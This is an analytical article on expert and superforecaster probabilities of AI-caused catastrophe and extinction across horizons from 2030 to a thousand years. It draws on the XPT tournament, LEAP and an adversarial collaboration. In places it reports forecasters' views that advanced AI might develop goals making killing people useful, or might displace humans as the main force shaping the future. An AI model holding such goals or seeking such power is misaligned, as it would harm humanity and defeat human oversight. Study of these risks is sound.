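Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and could revise their answers after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of specialists. In the fourth, everyone read the other teams' forecasts and arguments before a final revision. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

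*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions and added little after the first couple of weeks.

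The organisers could pay for accuracy only where they would learn the outcome reasonably soon, so they promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave a probability and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the closest predictions earned the highest scores. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued for this method because feedback about existential risk comes too slowly for ordinary scoring. The organisers also rewarded persuasive arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the money was for things other than predicting extinction.

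Hadshar gives these median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

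In relative terms, the two groups disagree far more about the near future than about the whole century. The experts' probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. Someone who saw only the 2100 figures would badly underestimate the relative gap for the next few years.

### Yearly rates between the dates

Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, so the three periods last about 8, 28 and 78 years. The average hazard rate between two dates is the yearly risk over that period if humanity survives to the first date. The experts gave humanity a 98.9% chance of avoiding extinction from AI until 2050 and a 97% chance until 2100. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a 98.1% chance of surviving from 2050 to 2100 if humanity reaches 2050, or a risk of about 0.039% a year.

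| Average risk per year | Late 2022 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| Extinction, experts | 0.002% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Catastrophe, experts | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |

In three of the four rows, the yearly risk is lowest before 2031, highest from 2031 to 2050, and somewhat lower afterwards. A transition risk would look roughly like this if nobody knew the date of the transition. In the fourth row, the superforecasters' forecast of extinction, the yearly risk after 2050 is almost five times the risk in the two decades before.

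The experts' answers for 2050 and 2100 fit a constant hazard rate, but their answer for 2030 is far lower than that rate implies. A constant rate that reaches 3% by 2100 gives 1.1% by 2050, which is exactly their median, and 0.3% by 2030, which is about 16 times what they said. The superforecasters' figures for catastrophe follow the same pattern. A constant rate gives 0.77% by 2050, close to the 0.73% they stated, but 0.22% by 2030, far above the 0.01% they stated. Both groups evidently thought that the AI of the 2020s would be much less dangerous than what came later.

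The 3,800-fold rise is less impressive than it sounds because the starting figure is tiny. A forecaster who writes 0.0001%, or one in a million, probably hasn't calculated it. It may just mean "practically impossible" on a form that asks for a number. If the superforecasters' median for 2030 had been 0.01%, less than a hundredth of a percentage point higher, the rise would have been 38-fold. The rise between 2050 and 2100 deserves more trust because it starts from a larger number.

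### Nuclear war, asteroids and pandemics

The same superforecasters also gave probabilities for dangers that should be more like ongoing risks. If they had raised every answer only because the form showed a later date, these probabilities should have grown about as much as those for AI. The table lists the slowest growth first, using medians that Hadshar reports. At a constant hazard rate, low probabilities would grow by a factor of a little under ten, in line with the length of the period.

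| Superforecasters' forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Growth, 2030 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% | 8-fold |
| Extinction from natural disasters | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% | 11-fold |
| Natural catastrophe | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 19-fold |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 74-fold |
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 213-fold |
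| AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 3,800-fold |

The forecast for extinction from natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts, fits a constant rate of one in two million a year almost exactly. The forecast for nuclear catastrophe also stays close to a constant rate, at 0.06% or 0.07% a year until 2050 and 0.045% after that. The AI forecast departs much further from a constant rate. Someone who only wanted each number to be a little bigger than the last would have had no reason to treat asteroids and AI so differently, so this contrast is better evidence of real thought about timing than the steepness of the AI figures alone.

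The time period also affects how AI risk compares with nuclear risk, so a claim that forecasters fear one more than the other should include a date. Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030, but less than twice as likely by 2100. They considered extinction from nuclear weapons ten times as likely as extinction from AI by 2030, but extinction from AI three times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons by 2050 and five times as likely by 2100.

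Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, yet the superforecasters' yearly risk of extinction from them is ten times higher after 2050 than before 2031, while their yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe falls slightly. They may have expected future arsenals to be much deadlier. They may also have had trouble with very small probabilities and treated extinction within eight years as unthinkable. Growth in the forecasts is about 9 times steeper for extinction than for catastrophe with nuclear weapons, and about 18 times steeper with AI. Some of the steepness in the AI extinction forecasts therefore probably has little to do with AI.

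Clancy also converted the tournament's forecasts of pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity into yearly rates for three periods: before 2030, 2030 to 2050, and after 2050. The superforecasters' rate for natural pathogens falls from 0.07% to 0.06% and then 0.04%, while their rate for genetically engineered pathogens is 0.04%, 0.06% and 0.05%. The biosecurity specialists' rates change more. Their rate for engineered pathogens nearly doubles, from 0.18% to 0.35%, and then drops to 0.05%. However, only 14 of these specialists took part, and Clancy considers the changes weak evidence because most are small compared with the uncertainty in the medians.

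The drop after 2050 may reflect expectations about AI more than views about biology. A pandemic can't happen once humans are extinct, and a world that AI has transformed might be able to prevent one. To allow for this, Clancy estimated each group's probability that extinction or a transformation by AI would come first, and recalculated the forecasts for a world where neither happens. The specialists' probability of an engineered pandemic by 2100 rose from 10.25% to 14.62%, and their yearly risk after 2050 rose from 0.05% to 0.13%. A slowly growing probability can therefore reflect a belief that some other event will end the danger, even if the form doesn't mention that event.

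Clancy also tried a pessimistic forecast near the 90th percentile of the specialists: 5% by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 25% by 2100. With the same adjustment, the yearly risk starts at 0.75%, falls to 0.34% between 2030 and 2050, and then rises to 0.64%. There is no obvious reason for the risk to dip in the middle period. The most worried specialists may have given too high a figure for 2030, just as ordinary forecasters seem to have overestimated the chance that Assad would fall within three months. But Clancy read the three figures off three separate charts, so they may come from three different specialists.

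### Growth compared with the forecasters' own AGI dates

If AI becomes dangerous only with AGI, and is equally dangerous whenever AGI arrives, the superforecasters' probabilities of catastrophe should be proportional to the chances they gave of AGI existing (1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100). Dividing their 2.13% chance of catastrophe by 2100 by the 74.8% chance of AGI by then gives about a 2.8% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Multiplying that by the chances of AGI by 2030 and 2050 gives the expected probabilities of catastrophe by those dates.

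| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, stated | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Expected from AGI dates | 0.03% | 0.58% | 2.13% |
| Expected from a constant hazard rate | 0.22% | 0.77% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction, stated | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Expected from AGI dates | 0.005% | 0.10% | 0.38% |
| Expected from a constant hazard rate | 0.04% | 0.14% | 0.38% |

The AGI dates predict the superforecasters' probabilities of catastrophe well. The constant rate does slightly better for 2050, but its probability for 2030 is more than 20 times theirs. This is the clearest sign in the tournament that a group's probabilities of catastrophe grow about as fast as its own beliefs about AGI timing imply.

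The extinction figures rise more steeply than the AGI forecasts do. A delay between AGI and extinction could explain this. If extinction takes about fifteen years to follow AGI, the expected figure for 2050 falls from 0.10% to 0.04%, close to the 0.03% they gave. The teams' written arguments make a delay plausible. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult to organise, that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. These are mainly reasons to think extinction is unlikely at any date, but they are also reasons to think it would be slow.

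The experts' forecasts also imply a delay between AGI's arrival and extinction. They gave AGI a 9% chance of existing by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). They gave extinction by 2100 a 3% chance, which implies at least a 3% chance of extinction if AGI arrives by then. If that risk applied as soon as AGI arrived, the chance of extinction by 2030 would be at least 9% of 3%, or 0.27%, but they put it at only 0.02%. Perhaps they thought that the first AGI would be too weak to destroy humanity, or that eight years left too little time.

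How consistent the answers are depends on what forecasters mean by AGI. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, and defined it as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the economy as deeply. Among superforecasters who answered this later survey, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.225% without the assumption and 1% with it. Among experts, it was 2% without the assumption and 6% with it.

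These answers imply an upper limit on the probability respondents could have given to AGI by 2070. For the superforecasters, the limit is 22.5%. If AGI were more likely than that, a 1% chance of extinction in worlds with AGI would put the overall chance of extinction above 0.225%. The same calculation gives a limit of 33% for the experts. Both limits are approximate because they combine medians. Still, 22.5% is well below the roughly 42% for 2070 found by drawing a straight line between the superforecasters' earlier AGI forecasts for 2050 and 2100. If AGI arrives that late, most of the danger should fall after 2050, which fits the superforecasters' steep forecast for extinction better than their flatter one for catastrophe.

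### Ways the tournament could have shaped the curve

The forecasts for 2030 will be scored against what happens, whereas those for 2050 and 2100 were scored on how well they predicted other people's forecasts (reciprocal scoring). Nobody would be left to collect a prize for accuracy after extinction, so a forecaster who cared only about money would put the risk by 2030 at zero. Reciprocal scoring doesn't create this incentive. If even some participants responded to it in their 2030 forecasts, the curve would be steeper between 2030 and 2050, which is where it is steepest. The natural-disaster forecasts suggest that the effect was small, since they had the same rewards and barely depart from a constant rate.

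The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewarded people for predicting the group's answers, which can be wrong even when the group agrees. People could still score well without giving up an unusual view of their own. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which may be because they form a small social circle and had discussed forecasts with one another for years. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. There is some evidence that people who score well this way are also accurate about the near future, but none for forecasts decades ahead.

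The people with the best reciprocal scores were less worried, especially about nearer dates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, only 16 people, the median chance of extinction from AI was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.002% by 2050 and 0.088% by 2100. The 2050 figure is a fifteenth of the median for all superforecasters, while the 2100 figure is about a quarter. Giving these people more weight would therefore lower the estimates and put a larger share of the risk after 2050. The five top-scoring experts gave 0.0003%, 0.08% and 0.24%, with only a threefold rise after 2050, but five people are too few to tell us much about how estimates change with the date.

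Earlier estimates may also have influenced the answers for 2100. A commenter on Hadshar's post found seven previous forecasts in the background material that participants received on AI risk: four of 5%, one of 10%, one of 0 to 10%, and one of 0.05%. The commenter suspected that experts hesitated to move far from these numbers. A participant who had put the risk of extinction at 22% thought that many people didn't want to seem more extreme than the best-known pessimists. If they were right, forecasters may have started with a familiar figure for the century, then reduced it for 2050 and again for 2030. Their estimates would then rise steeply from 2030 to 2100 even if they had never considered the yearly risk.

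Seeing the dates together didn't prevent every mistake. One participant recalled a "shocking number" of bad answers in the tournament, including higher probabilities by 2030 than by 2050, and did not know whether the organisers had removed them. The medians would hide a modest number of such errors, as well as identical answers for every date. The Forecasting Research Institute has released the individual forecasts, so an analyst could calculate how much each person's probability rises between dates and compare it with that person's AGI dates. This would show whether the good fit for catastrophe holds for individuals or only for the medians.

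### Slow and rapid progress in 2026

The XPT's figures date from the month before ChatGPT's release. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey, is more recent and has a broader panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduced the project, describes 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people in the technology industry, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

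Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panelists gave the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe on the scale used in the XPT. They answered for 2030, 2050 and 2100 under two assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by then. The table compares the experts' medians reported by the Forecasting Research Institute with the probabilities from a constant hazard rate that gives the same figure for 2100.

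| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, stated | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Slow progress, constant hazard rate | 0.12% | 0.7% | 2% |
| Rapid progress, stated | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid progress, constant hazard rate | 0.6% | 3.4% | 10% |

The rapid-progress answers lie a little above the constant-rate curve. They imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year afterwards. The slow-progress answers start below the curve. They imply a risk of 0.02% a year until 2030, 0.05% a year between 2030 and 2050, and 0.02% a year after 2050.

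The slow-progress figures rise more steeply at first, growing by a factor of 12.5 between 2030 and 2050, against a factor of 5 under rapid progress. Experts responded to the timing assumption in the right direction, since someone who must assume that AI is only an assistant in 2030 has little reason to put much danger before that date.

The later rapid-progress figures are more surprising. In that scenario AI has matched or overtaken the best people by 2030, yet the median expert's probability doubles between 2050 and 2100, so half of the 10% total arises more than twenty years after that transition. If the danger came mainly from the transition, most of the probability should fall within a few years of it, and the answers for 2050 and 2100 should be almost the same.

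Some experts may expect a long struggle to control increasingly capable AI systems, with each new generation adding risk. Others may have had in mind AI's part in wars, pandemics and other persistent dangers. In their written explanations, forecasters who attributed a large share of all catastrophic risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. On that view, AI becomes an ongoing risk because those dangers are ongoing. But 1%, 5% and 10% are also round numbers that a person might give for the three dates without thinking much about the years between them.

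The experts' probability of catastrophe by 2030 is 12.5 times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. For both 2050 and 2100, it is five times as high. If the speed of progress affected only the timing of a catastrophe, the ratio would keep falling after 2050. The experts therefore seem to believe that a fast arrival is more dangerous in itself, or that slow progress until 2030 makes very capable AI much less likely to arrive this century at all. The written explanations support the first possibility. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.

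Each of these figures assumes a pace of progress, so none is an overall forecast. Combining them requires the probability of each scenario. LEAP's question about the scenarios involved predicting how other people would later judge AI progress, and it is easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* misreported the answers and needed a correction. A straightforward probability for each scenario would have to come from a different question.

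### The missing comparison with the public

The institute's summary gives the experts' medians for this catastrophe but not those of superforecasters or the public. The public's answers would be LEAP's strongest test of scope insensitivity, because most people lack both the superforecasters' practice at forecasting events by a given date and firm views about when AGI will come. They are therefore the most likely to give similar answers for 2030 and 2100.

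The slow scenario would be especially useful for testing whether respondents consider the date. In a survey that specifies no scenario, a person who answers 5% for all three dates could justify this by saying that superintelligence will arrive before 2030. The slow scenario rules out such AI by 2030. To answer 5% for all three dates there, the person would have to believe that AI that merely assists workers has a 5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity within five years, and that AI then poses almost no further danger for the rest of the century, whatever it becomes. Few people can believe that, so a large number of equal answers would be good evidence that respondents were ignoring the date even when they saw all three together.

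This would be visible only in individual answers, which the institute has already used correctly for another question. To find how much of all catastrophic risk experts attribute to AI, it calculated each respondent's share and then took the median, which was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. It could just as easily divide each respondent's probability for 2100 by their probability for 2050.

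LEAP's AGI forecasts offer a rough check on the experts' catastrophe forecasts. The experts' chance of AGI before 2100 was about twice their chance of AGI by 2050, and their median probabilities of catastrophe also double over that period in both scenarios. This match is limited reassurance because the AGI forecasts cover all possible rates of progress, whereas each catastrophe forecast assumes one. The probability of catastrophe should grow much less after 2050 if AGI is certain to arrive by 2030 than if it is still decades away, yet it doubles in both scenarios.

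### What the near-term results say about 2100

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were known, presumably counting each date as a separate question. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that occurred on three tests of language models, covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome that superforecasters had considered only 2.3% likely and experts 8.6% likely.

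Such errors about the pace of AI can make a forecast for 2050 much too low while barely affecting the one for 2100. If very capable AI comes sooner than the superforecasters expected, more of the risk falls before 2050, but they already thought AGI would probably exist by 2100. In forecasts the Forecasting Research Institute collected in spring 2026, superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2047, roughly twice what XPT superforecasters had given it by 2050. If the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives is still 2.8%, the chance of catastrophe by 2047 is about 1.1%, well above the XPT's 0.73% for 2050. By 2100, with an 80% chance that AGI has arrived, it is about 2.3%, close to the original 2.13%. These calculations are only a rough guide because the two projects define AGI differently.

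The results don't show which group to believe about the long run, though many people expected them to. Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on questions within the experts' own fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups did substantially better than educated members of the public. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of any long-term risk by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

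The absence of a correlation doesn't mean that the 2100 figures are equally accurate. Many of the resolved questions were about rare events that didn't happen or trends that continued, and the typical individual forecaster did worse than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Skill at such questions might have little to do with skill at judging a technology that doesn't yet exist. The results also don't show whether people adjust their probabilities properly for longer periods. Testing that would require comparing the accuracy of forecasters whose probabilities rise in line with their own AGI dates with that of forecasters whose probabilities don't.

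More questions resolve in 2030, and *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a plan to compare the same people's accuracy for 2024, 2030 and 2050. Humanity's survival past 2030 would barely help to show which group's extinction forecasts were better, because the median probability of survival was 99.9999% among superforecasters and 99.98% among experts. The tournament's AGI question will be more informative, since superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance of existing by 2030 and experts gave it 9%. A date for AGI would also make it possible to check how much of the risk that each group assigned to later decades was still justified.

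## Horizons beyond 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked forecasters about the centuries after 2100. In a survey at the end of the XPT, participants gave probabilities of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al.) reports a 2023 follow-up in which 22 people gave probabilities for the next thousand years. Both times, the group less worried about this century placed a larger share of its estimated risk after 2100.

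### Extinction by 2100 and by 2200

Participants in the closing survey answered under two assumptions. One was that AGI, meaning cheap AI able to replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The other was that transformative AI arrives by then. The organisers defined its arrival as a year in which the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. The table gives the medians that Hadshar reports. Its last column shows what the answer for 2200 would be if the danger began in 2070 and the yearly risk stayed constant.

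| Assumption | Group | By 2100 | By 2200 | By 2200 at a constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 78 superforecasters | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| AGI by 2070 | 23 AI experts | 6% | 7% | 24% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 78 superforecasters | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 23 AI experts | 3% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' answers for AGI suggest that most of the risk comes during the transition to AGI and has passed by 2100. Six of their seven percentage points fall within a few decades of AGI's arrival, and the next century adds one. The answers for the two horizons are understandably close because the question fixes AGI's arrival date, so the experts don't have to allow for AGI first appearing in the 2150s.

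The superforecasters' answers triple, which is almost as fast as they would rise under a constant hazard rate. If AGI arrived in 2050 instead of 2070, a constant rate would turn 1% by 2100 into about 3% by 2200. The superforecasters may therefore see advanced AI as an ongoing risk, or they may expect a single catastrophe that unfolds slowly and could end after 2100. AGI that arrives in 2065, for example, would have only 35 years to wipe out humanity before 2100. An answer for 2300 would help distinguish these beliefs. It should be about 5% if they expect the danger to continue at the same rate, and closer to 3% if they mostly expect a single slow catastrophe.

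Superforecasters also had a reason to picture AGI arriving late, since in the same survey they gave it only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Someone who thinks AGI is unlikely by 2070 will probably imagine that, if it does arrive by then, it will arrive shortly before 2070, which leaves less time for a catastrophe before 2100.

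Superforecasters and experts disagree much less about the 22nd century than about this one. Assuming transformative AI, both groups' probability of catastrophe is two percentage points higher by 2200 than by 2100. Assuming AGI, the superforecasters' probability rises by two points over that century and the experts' by one, although the experts' probability for the period to 2100 is six times as high.

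The wording of the question limits what can be inferred from these figures. Participants in the closing survey gave the probability of "human extinction", with no cause named, whereas the main tournament's question was about extinction caused by AI and counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. Superforecasters in the main tournament also gave 1% to extinction from all causes by 2100, without assuming AGI. Their 1% in the closing survey might therefore mean that AGI hardly changed their overall estimate, even though it is more than four times what they had given for AI alone. The upper limits these answers seemed to place on the chance of AGI by 2070 also hold only if respondents were considering only extinction caused by AI.

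Most of the superforecasters' two-point increase after 2100 probably comes from AI or from causes that nobody named. Their medians for extinction by 2100 from nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to only 0.09%, so another century of those risks would account for a small part of the increase.

With 23 experts, the median is the twelfth-highest answer, so one or two people could move it from 7% to 10% or down to 6%. The difference between the experts' answers for AGI and transformative AI is also hard to interpret. They may have thought that an economy growing by 15% a year is a sign that people have AI under control. Of the 22 participants in the follow-up project, ten thought such growth by 2070 would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect.

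Superforecasters in another exercise also expected much of the danger to come late. Joe Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises* reports that they gave a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. They also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying the 40% by the 6% gives a 2.4% chance by 2200, not counting any catastrophe from AGI that arrives after 2070, so more than half of the danger they saw comes after 2070. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, so the 6% doesn't conflict with the XPT's 3%.

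### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

The follow-up project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics from the XPT who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, nine of whom were superforecasters. The 11 members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put that chance above 10%. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

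The project's main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. During the project, the sceptics' median probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers added a survey with longer horizons and a wider set of outcomes. Six of the outcomes were severe:

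- extinction because people use AI to cause it
- extinction because AI intends it
- extinction as an unintended effect of AI
- a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level
- very low well-being, mainly because people use AI to do harm
- very low well-being, mainly because of AI itself, through accidents or the wrong goals

Well-being counted as very low if people in the median country rated their lives below 4 out of 10. In 2020–2022, the median country was Bolivia, with a rating of about 5.7. Participants had to assume that nothing other than AI would wipe out humanity. They gave the probability that one of the six outcomes would happen in each of three periods, and the probability that none would happen in the next thousand years. The last two columns of the table convert their medians into an average yearly risk, treating the six outcomes as one event that can happen only once.

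| Period | Sceptics | Concerned | Sceptics, per year | Concerned, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 0.10% | 0.56% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% | 0.14% | 0.05% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.002% |
| None within 1,000 years | 70% | 60% | | |

The survey's best-known results, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, come from subtracting the last row from 100%. Adding up the three periods instead gives 39.6% for the sceptics and 39% for the concerned group. Medians of different questions don't have to add up, so the sceptics' thousand-year figure could be 30% or about 40%, depending on the method.

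The concerned group clearly forecast a transition risk. The yearly risk it predicted falls by more than 90% after 2100 and by a similar proportion after 2200. These participants can't have been adding a little probability for each longer period, because they gave the longest period the lowest probability.

The sceptics' yearly risk peaks in the 22nd century and then drops by three-quarters, although Rosenberg and colleagues describe them as spreading their probability more evenly over the thousand years. The period from 2200 to 3023 is eight times as long as the one before it but gets less than twice the probability. If the 22nd century's yearly risk had continued, the probability for that last period would have been about 55% instead of 20%. The sceptics may have expected humanity to learn to live safely with AI. They may also have shown scope insensitivity, with no real sense of how much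 longer 823 years is than 100.

### Widening the outcome and lengthening the period

The sceptics' probability rises from 0.12% to 30% when the question covers both a wider set of outcomes and a longer period. The survey also includes a figure for the wider outcomes by 2100, so the effects of the two changes can be separated.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned | Concerned ÷ sceptics | Gap in percentage points |
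|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 |
| Any of the six outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the six outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

Widening the outcome multiplied the sceptics' probability by 63, while extending the period to a thousand years multiplied it by only four. The wider outcome also did most to reduce the ratio between the two groups' probabilities. But it increased the gap between them from 20 to 27 percentage points, and only the longer period reduced that gap. Whether timing seems to explain most of the convergence therefore depends on whether one measures disagreement as a ratio or a difference. The ratio is more useful for understanding why the sceptics considered existential catastrophe by 2100 so unlikely, and the main reason was evidently how extreme the outcome is.

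The medians for each outcome by 2100 make this clearer.

| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction through human misuse of AI | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Extinction intended by AI | 0.02% | 12% |
| Unintended extinction from AI | 0.01% | 3% |
| Population falls by more than half | 1% | 5% |
| Very low well-being, mainly from misuse | 4% | 2% |
| Very low well-being, mainly from AI itself | 2.5% | 1% |

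The three kinds of extinction add up to 0.06% for the sceptics, less than a hundredth of their total, and 15.5% for the concerned group, about two-thirds of theirs. The sceptics gave higher probabilities than the concerned group to both kinds of very low well-being.

The 30% total leaves about 22 percentage points for the years after 2100. The survey does not break down those points by type of outcome, so the sceptics' probability of extinction within a thousand years depends on what share they would have assigned to extinction.

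| Extinction's share of the sceptics' outcomes after 2100 | Their implied chance of extinction within 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| Under 1%, as before 2100 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2% |
| Two-thirds, as for the concerned group before 2100 | 15% |

Applying the two-thirds share to the concerned group's 40% gives about 26%. Even under the assumption that brings the groups closest, they would be further apart on extinction than they are at 30% and 40%. If the sceptics' share stayed the same as before 2100, the concerned group's extinction figure would be more than 100 times the sceptics' figure.

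The sceptics' arguments differ on whether extinction would make up a larger share of catastrophe risk over longer horizons. One sceptic, under the alias James, said that their view of existential risk "would be substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, partly because killing everyone would take a long time. This implies that extinction's share would rise. But sceptics also argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down every last person, and that argument applies equally after 2100.

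The XPT's closing survey suggests that extinction would remain a small share of the sceptics' probability of any severe outcome, at least until 2200. Superforecasters' probability of extinction by 2200 was three times their probability of extinction by 2100, while the sceptics' probability of any severe outcome grew by a factor of 2.6 between the same dates. If the sceptics' probability of extinction also tripled, it would reach only about 0.2% by 2200, still about 1% of their probability of any severe outcome. This is a rough comparison, since the XPT question assumed AGI by 2070. However, nothing in the data suggests that the sceptics expected extinction to become the usual outcome soon after 2100.

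### How much of the disagreement is about timing

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that an important source of the disagreement is different expectations about the pace of AI. The groups hardly differed about when AI will become very capable, but they did differ about how long it would then take to gain power over the world. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

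To measure this, the organisers asked participants in what year, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. AI would need to have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three sceptics answered "Never", which Rosenberg and colleagues take to mean that they thought it less than 50% likely ever to happen.

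The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting centuries of delay. Many important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and machines might take much longer to master physical work than mental work. AI might run out of useful training data. Companies and governments might choose not to use it widely. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

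The displacement dates are a weaker measure of timing than they look. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project asked whether displacement would include people choosing to follow trustworthy AI advisers or gradually merging with machines. The institute replied that the question was "highly imperfect" and allowed for good outcomes, but it still considered the 405-year gap a sign that the groups expect very different futures.

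The sceptics' dates also don't match their forecasts of harm very well. Adding up their forecasts for each period puts about half of their thousand-year risk before 2200, some 250 years before they expect AI to displace humans. Much of what they feared was evidently harm from AI that people still control, such as the largest item on their list for 2100, very low well-being through misuse. The concerned group's dates and forecasts are consistent, with displacement expected in 2045 and the risk concentrated before 2100.

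If the experts and superforecasters disagreed only about timing, their forecasts should match once they assume the same arrival date for AGI. The closing survey of the XPT allows a rough test because it asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who took it, the experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was nine times the superforecasters' before they made this assumption. With the assumption, the experts' median for extinction was six times the superforecasters' for 2100 and a little over twice theirs for 2200. Timing therefore seems to explain a good part of the relative gap, though some of the narrowing may come from other causes of extinction, which participants could include in the closing survey. The absolute gap grew from about two percentage points to five for 2100 and four for 2200.

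The rest of the disagreement concerns what powerful AI would do. Concerned participants thought a sufficiently advanced system would probably develop goals that make killing people useful or an acceptable side effect. Sceptics agreed that such goals were possible but saw no strong reason to expect them over harmless ones. They also expected people to respond well to early signs of danger. If superintelligence arrives later, society has more time to prepare, but a person can hold any of these views while expecting it next year.

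The choice of participants also made some convergence likely, because the organisers selected the groups for their disagreement about catastrophe by 2100. People chosen for extreme answers to one question usually give less extreme answers to others, because answers to different questions are not perfectly correlated. The groups would probably have been closer together on many other questions about AI, including ones that kept the 2100 horizon.

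### Two meanings of a one-in-three chance

The 30% and 40% could reflect a shared belief that AI will probably remain dangerous until something goes badly wrong. They could also be figures that careful people give when they don't know the answer. Many participants stressed that their long-range forecasts were speculative, and Rosenberg and colleagues write that there is no evidence anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods.

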